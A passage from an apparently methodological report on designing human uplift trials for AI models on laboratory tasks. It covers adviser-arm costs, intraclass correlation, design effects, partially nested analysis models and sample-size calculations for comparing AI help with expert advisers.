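These figures leave out absences and training. If each adviser misses 5% of shifts, about 24 of the 78 sessions will be missing at least one of the seven advisers. A reserve on paid standby at every session would cut that to three or four sessions and add 312 hours. Two days of training for 16 people (the 14 advisers and two reserves) adds another 256. The total is then 2,752 hours, or about $413,000.

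METR reports that most of the trial's costs were fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place, but an adviser arm also needs 76 more participants. At an assumed $20 an hour, their 11,856 hours would cost $237,000. This would bring the cost of the whole arm to about $650,000, a third of the original budget, before materials and facilitators. The laboratory would also need room for about 115 people at a time instead of 77.

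METR still considers such trials affordable. It compares the $1.9 million with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions, and an estimated $0.4 million for a virology test. It suggests that AI companies could share the cost or government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

Time is a tighter constraint. The original trial took a team of four over a year, and the team would probably need a fifth person to recruit, train and schedule the specialists. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model.

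### Adviser effects and the design effect

The adviser effect is the variation in participants' results that comes from which adviser they had. Statisticians measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation that lies between advisers. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which adviser a participant has.

Even a small correlation (ρ) can mean large differences between advisers. For a yes-or-no result with an overall success rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the advisers' underlying success rates is √(ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)). If 40% of participants succeed and ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of advisers would have underlying success rates between 29% and 51%.

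Participants who share an adviser also share that adviser's strengths and mistakes, so ten people with one adviser provide less information about advisers in general than ten people with one each. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of participants per adviser. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent participants who would provide the same precision. With 14 advisers, *m* is 5.4 and the design effect at a correlation of 0.05 is 1.22, so the 76 participants provide as much precision as about 62 independent ones. With four advisers, *m* is 19 and the design effect is 1.9, so the same 76 people provide only as much precision as 40.

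| Advisers | Worth of 76 participants if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 73 | 62 | 53 |
| 8 | 70 | 53 | 41 |
| 4 | 64 | 40 | 27 |

Recruiting more participants without adding advisers helps less and less. The effective sample size can never exceed the number of advisers divided by ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of participants who share an adviser. If ρ is 0.05, a trial with four advisers and a thousand participants provides less information than 80 independent participants would.

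### Published values of the correlation

The published values found for this calculation all come from health care, not from advice on laboratory work. Psychotherapy is probably the closest comparison, since therapists also help people mainly by talking to them. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies by Baldwin and Imel, in which differences between therapists accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' results, a ρ of 0.05. *Therapist effects in real-world rehabilitation outcomes* gives a plausible range of 3% to 10%, although extreme estimates run from 0% to 47%.

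Correlations have been lower in other kinds of care. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials with clustering* (Flight, Allison and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed trials of leg-ulcer clinics, acupuncture, postnatal support and telephone befriending, and all four correlations were below 0.05. In *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, the median across 17 primary-care studies was 0.01, but those patients shared a medical practice, a weaker link than sharing a therapist.

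An adviser manual that doesn't specify the content of the advice might raise the correlation. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, therapists explained more of the variation when the therapy was more flexible, though the difference was statistically significant for only one outcome. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites an older meta-analysis in which therapists explained 8.6% of the variation on average, and more where they were inexperienced or had no manual.

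However, two eight-minute conversations are a small part of a four-hour session, so advisers may matter less than therapists do. Ali, Littlewood and colleagues (2014) point out in *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* that there is little evidence on brief help of this kind.

A reasonable approach is to plan for 0.05 and check that the trial would still be useful at 0.10. Roberts, Batistatou and Roberts (2015), in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, consider both values plausible for group treatments. Therapy trials often plan for 0.05, as *Increasing access to CBT for psychosis patients* does for six therapists with eight patients each.

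Organisers should not lower the assumed correlation because of a small pilot. A *Correction* to the plan for a back-pain trial reports that the researchers cut theirs from 0.05 to 0.01 after results from the first 40 participants gave an estimate near zero, but 40 people are too few to justify that change. Roberts and colleagues cite a trial of group therapy in which one estimate was exactly zero, yet its 95% confidence interval reached 0.29.

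Uneven caseloads increase the number of participants a trial needs. *Randomised controlled trial of a psychotherapeutic intervention to improve quality of life* allows for therapists with three to 23 patients each, and uses a design effect of 1.56 where the simple formula would give 1.50. An adviser trial can keep caseloads nearly equal by assigning participants to advisers at random instead of letting them choose.

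### Clustering in only one arm

People in the internet-only arm have no shared helper, so their results are independent apart from influences that affect every arm, such as a broken machine. People in the AI arm share a few models, but the trial is testing those specific models, so the organiser doesn't need to generalise to others of the same type. The organiser does want to generalise from the 14 advisers to similar specialists, because a finding that applied only to those 14 people would be of little interest.

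The design effect therefore applies only to the adviser arm, which makes this a partially nested design. For an outcome that is a measurement, such as a score, *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* (Candlish, Teare and colleagues, 2018) generally recommends a model that includes differences between helpers only in the arm that has them, and lets individual variation differ between arms.

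That model is unsuitable for a yes-or-no outcome. Roberts and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment made no difference, and the equivalent logistic model still found an effect. With a 10% success rate in both arms and a correlation of 0.1, it estimated that the treatment reduced the odds of success by about a third. The error arises because the model compares the result for a typical helper in one arm with an average over everybody in the other. In their simulations, a logistic model with a random intercept and a likelihood ratio test performed best. It treats each person without an adviser as a group of one.

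No model works well with very few advisers. Candlish and colleagues found no good model for three to six small groups with a low correlation, and they cite earlier advice to use at least eight groups and preferably 16. They also found that ignoring even a small correlation produces too many false positives. Flight and colleagues got similar results from every model they tried, including one that ignored clustering, but they caution that their four trials all had low correlations.

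If advisers rotate, the analysis needs a "multiple membership" model, which links each participant to several advisers in proportion to how much help each one gave. The chat platform should therefore record which adviser answered each question and how long they spent on it.

Rotating advisers among participants makes the adviser effect harder to see but doesn't remove it. If all 76 participants get equal help from all 14 advisers, no participant has better advisers than another, and the results will look independent. But the arm's success rate still depends on whether those 14 are better or worse than typical specialists, and researchers can no longer estimate the size of that effect from the data. An ordinary analysis would give a confidence interval that is too narrow for conclusions about other specialists. It's better to give each participant one adviser, use reserves only for absences,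 and analyse everyone under the adviser originally assigned.

The calculation changes if the same advisers serve two arms, such as one with text chat and one with video. In *Obsessive Compulsive Treatment Efficacy Trial (OCTET) comparing the clinical and cost effectiveness*, the same therapists support two self-managed treatments. A good therapist improves the results of both, so some of the differences between therapists cancel out when researchers compare the treatments.

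### Active Site's shortage of successes

With a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 75 people per arm would have given Hong and colleagues a 90% chance (the trial's statistical power) of detecting the rise they had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%.

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers calculated afterwards that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

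An organiser who adds an adviser arm has to guess one more success rate, which nobody has yet measured.

### How many participants each question needs

The standard sample-size formula follows from two requirements. For two arms of *n* people with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*. A result counts as significant at the two-sided 5% level if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Solving for *n* gives:

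*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To find out whether advisers help at all, suppose they raise success from 6.6% to 20%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.16) / 0.134² = 97

That is about 100 people per arm. Fisher's exact test, which Active Site used because successes were so rare, would need about 110. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need only about 76, but it can't show that participants did worse, and either AI or advisers could turn out to help more. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the number to about 164.

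Showing that AI is nearly as good as an adviser takes far more people. Suppose both arms really have a 40% success rate, and the organiser wants to show that AI is no more than 10 percentage points worse. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference (AI minus adviser) has to stay above −10 points. The same reasoning applies, but the 10-point margin replaces the difference between the rates:

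*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.10² = 376

A non-significant difference in a smaller trial is no substitute, because it can mean either that the arms are similar or that the trial was too small to detect a difference.

Both numbers apply only if participants are independent. The numbers below come from multiplying the adviser arm's term by the design effect, as Roberts and colleagues do, with a correlation of 0.05 and equally sized arms.

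| Advisers | People per arm to detect a rise from 6.6% to 20% | People per arm to show AI is at most 10 points worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | About 740 | Impossible |
| 8 | 166 | Impossible |
| 14 | 125 | About 1,120 |
| 30 | 106 | 535 |

With fewer than ten advisers, no number of participants is enough for the 10-point comparison, because the differences between advisers alone create too much uncertainty. With one adviser for every six people, the comparison would require about 420 participants per arm and 72 advisers, whose pay would total $1.7 million.

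The hypothetical arm of 76 participants is too small for either purpose. With 14 advisers, it has about 63% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 20%, and it reaches 80% power only if advisers raise the rate to about 24%. With four advisers, it has 49% power to detect the rise to 20%.

The share of the adviser's benefit that the AI provides would also be very uncertain. With the invented rates used earlier (20% with the internet alone, 35% with AI and 60% with an adviser), the share is 38%. In a trial with 76 people per arm and 14 advisers, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5% to 70%. Such a trial could show that the AI helps less than the adviser, but not how much less.

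Organisers may also want to know whether advisers help some participants, such as biology students, more than others. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing such a difference takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect.

### Ways to economise

Using partial progress as the main outcome reduces the required number of participants the most. If only 6.6% of people finish, a yes-or-no outcome treats everyone else the same, whether they gave up on the first day or failed at the last step. Suppose instead that staff place each participant in one of five ordered stages, with about a fifth of people in each, and that an adviser triples the odds of getting beyond any given stage. The trial would then need about 40 people per arm, based on a standard formula for ordered outcomes, compared with about 120 if it counted only those who finish. Neither figure accounts for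 clustering.

The saving depends on advisers helping at every stage. It also changes what the trial measures, because someone who gets further isn't necessarily more likely to finish. Active Site's AI arm was ahead on nearly every step but not in completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also found that their official milestones came too late in each task to distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had made none. Organisers should define the stages in advance, include early ones, and still report how many people finished.

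A smaller adviser arm saves money on both advisers and participants. With 38 people instead of 76, four advisers would be on duty at each session and their pay would fall to $187,000. That arm is large enough if advisers make a dramatic difference. With eight advisers in total, the trial would have about 98% power to detect a rise from 20% to 60%, but only about 42% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 20%. Roberts and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of participants, making the clustered arm (here, the adviser arm) slightly larger than the other is more efficient. However, their calculation does not include the extra $4,300 in advisers' pay for each person in that arm.

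A short pilot is the cheapest option. If 24 participants had advisers for ten days, with 12 participants at each session, the pilot would need two advisers on duty and cost $24,000 in adviser pay. With another 24 participants using only the internet, it would have about 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 60%. The organiser would have to leave out long tasks such as cell culture, and four advisers would be too few to provide a useful estimate of the adviser effect.

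Sharing on-call advisers keeps all 76 participants and costs the same as halving the arm. With four advisers on duty, the average wait is 14 minutes if participants must wait for their own adviser. Under the same queueing assumptions, it falls to about two minutes if any free adviser can answer, because nobody queues for one adviser while another is idle. Four on duty would therefore be enough, saving 936 hours and $140,000. The organiser could still spread the shifts among 14 people, who would each work 89 hours instead of 156 and might be easier to recruit as a result.

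Sharing advisers has the same drawbacks as rotating them. A new adviser has to read the earlier conversation before answering and may contradict a colleague, and the researchers are less able to measure the adviser effect. As a compromise, each participant's own adviser could answer when on duty and free, and any question still unanswered after five minutes could go to another adviser. Participants could then still get most of their help from one person, if the rota puts the two on duty together often enough.
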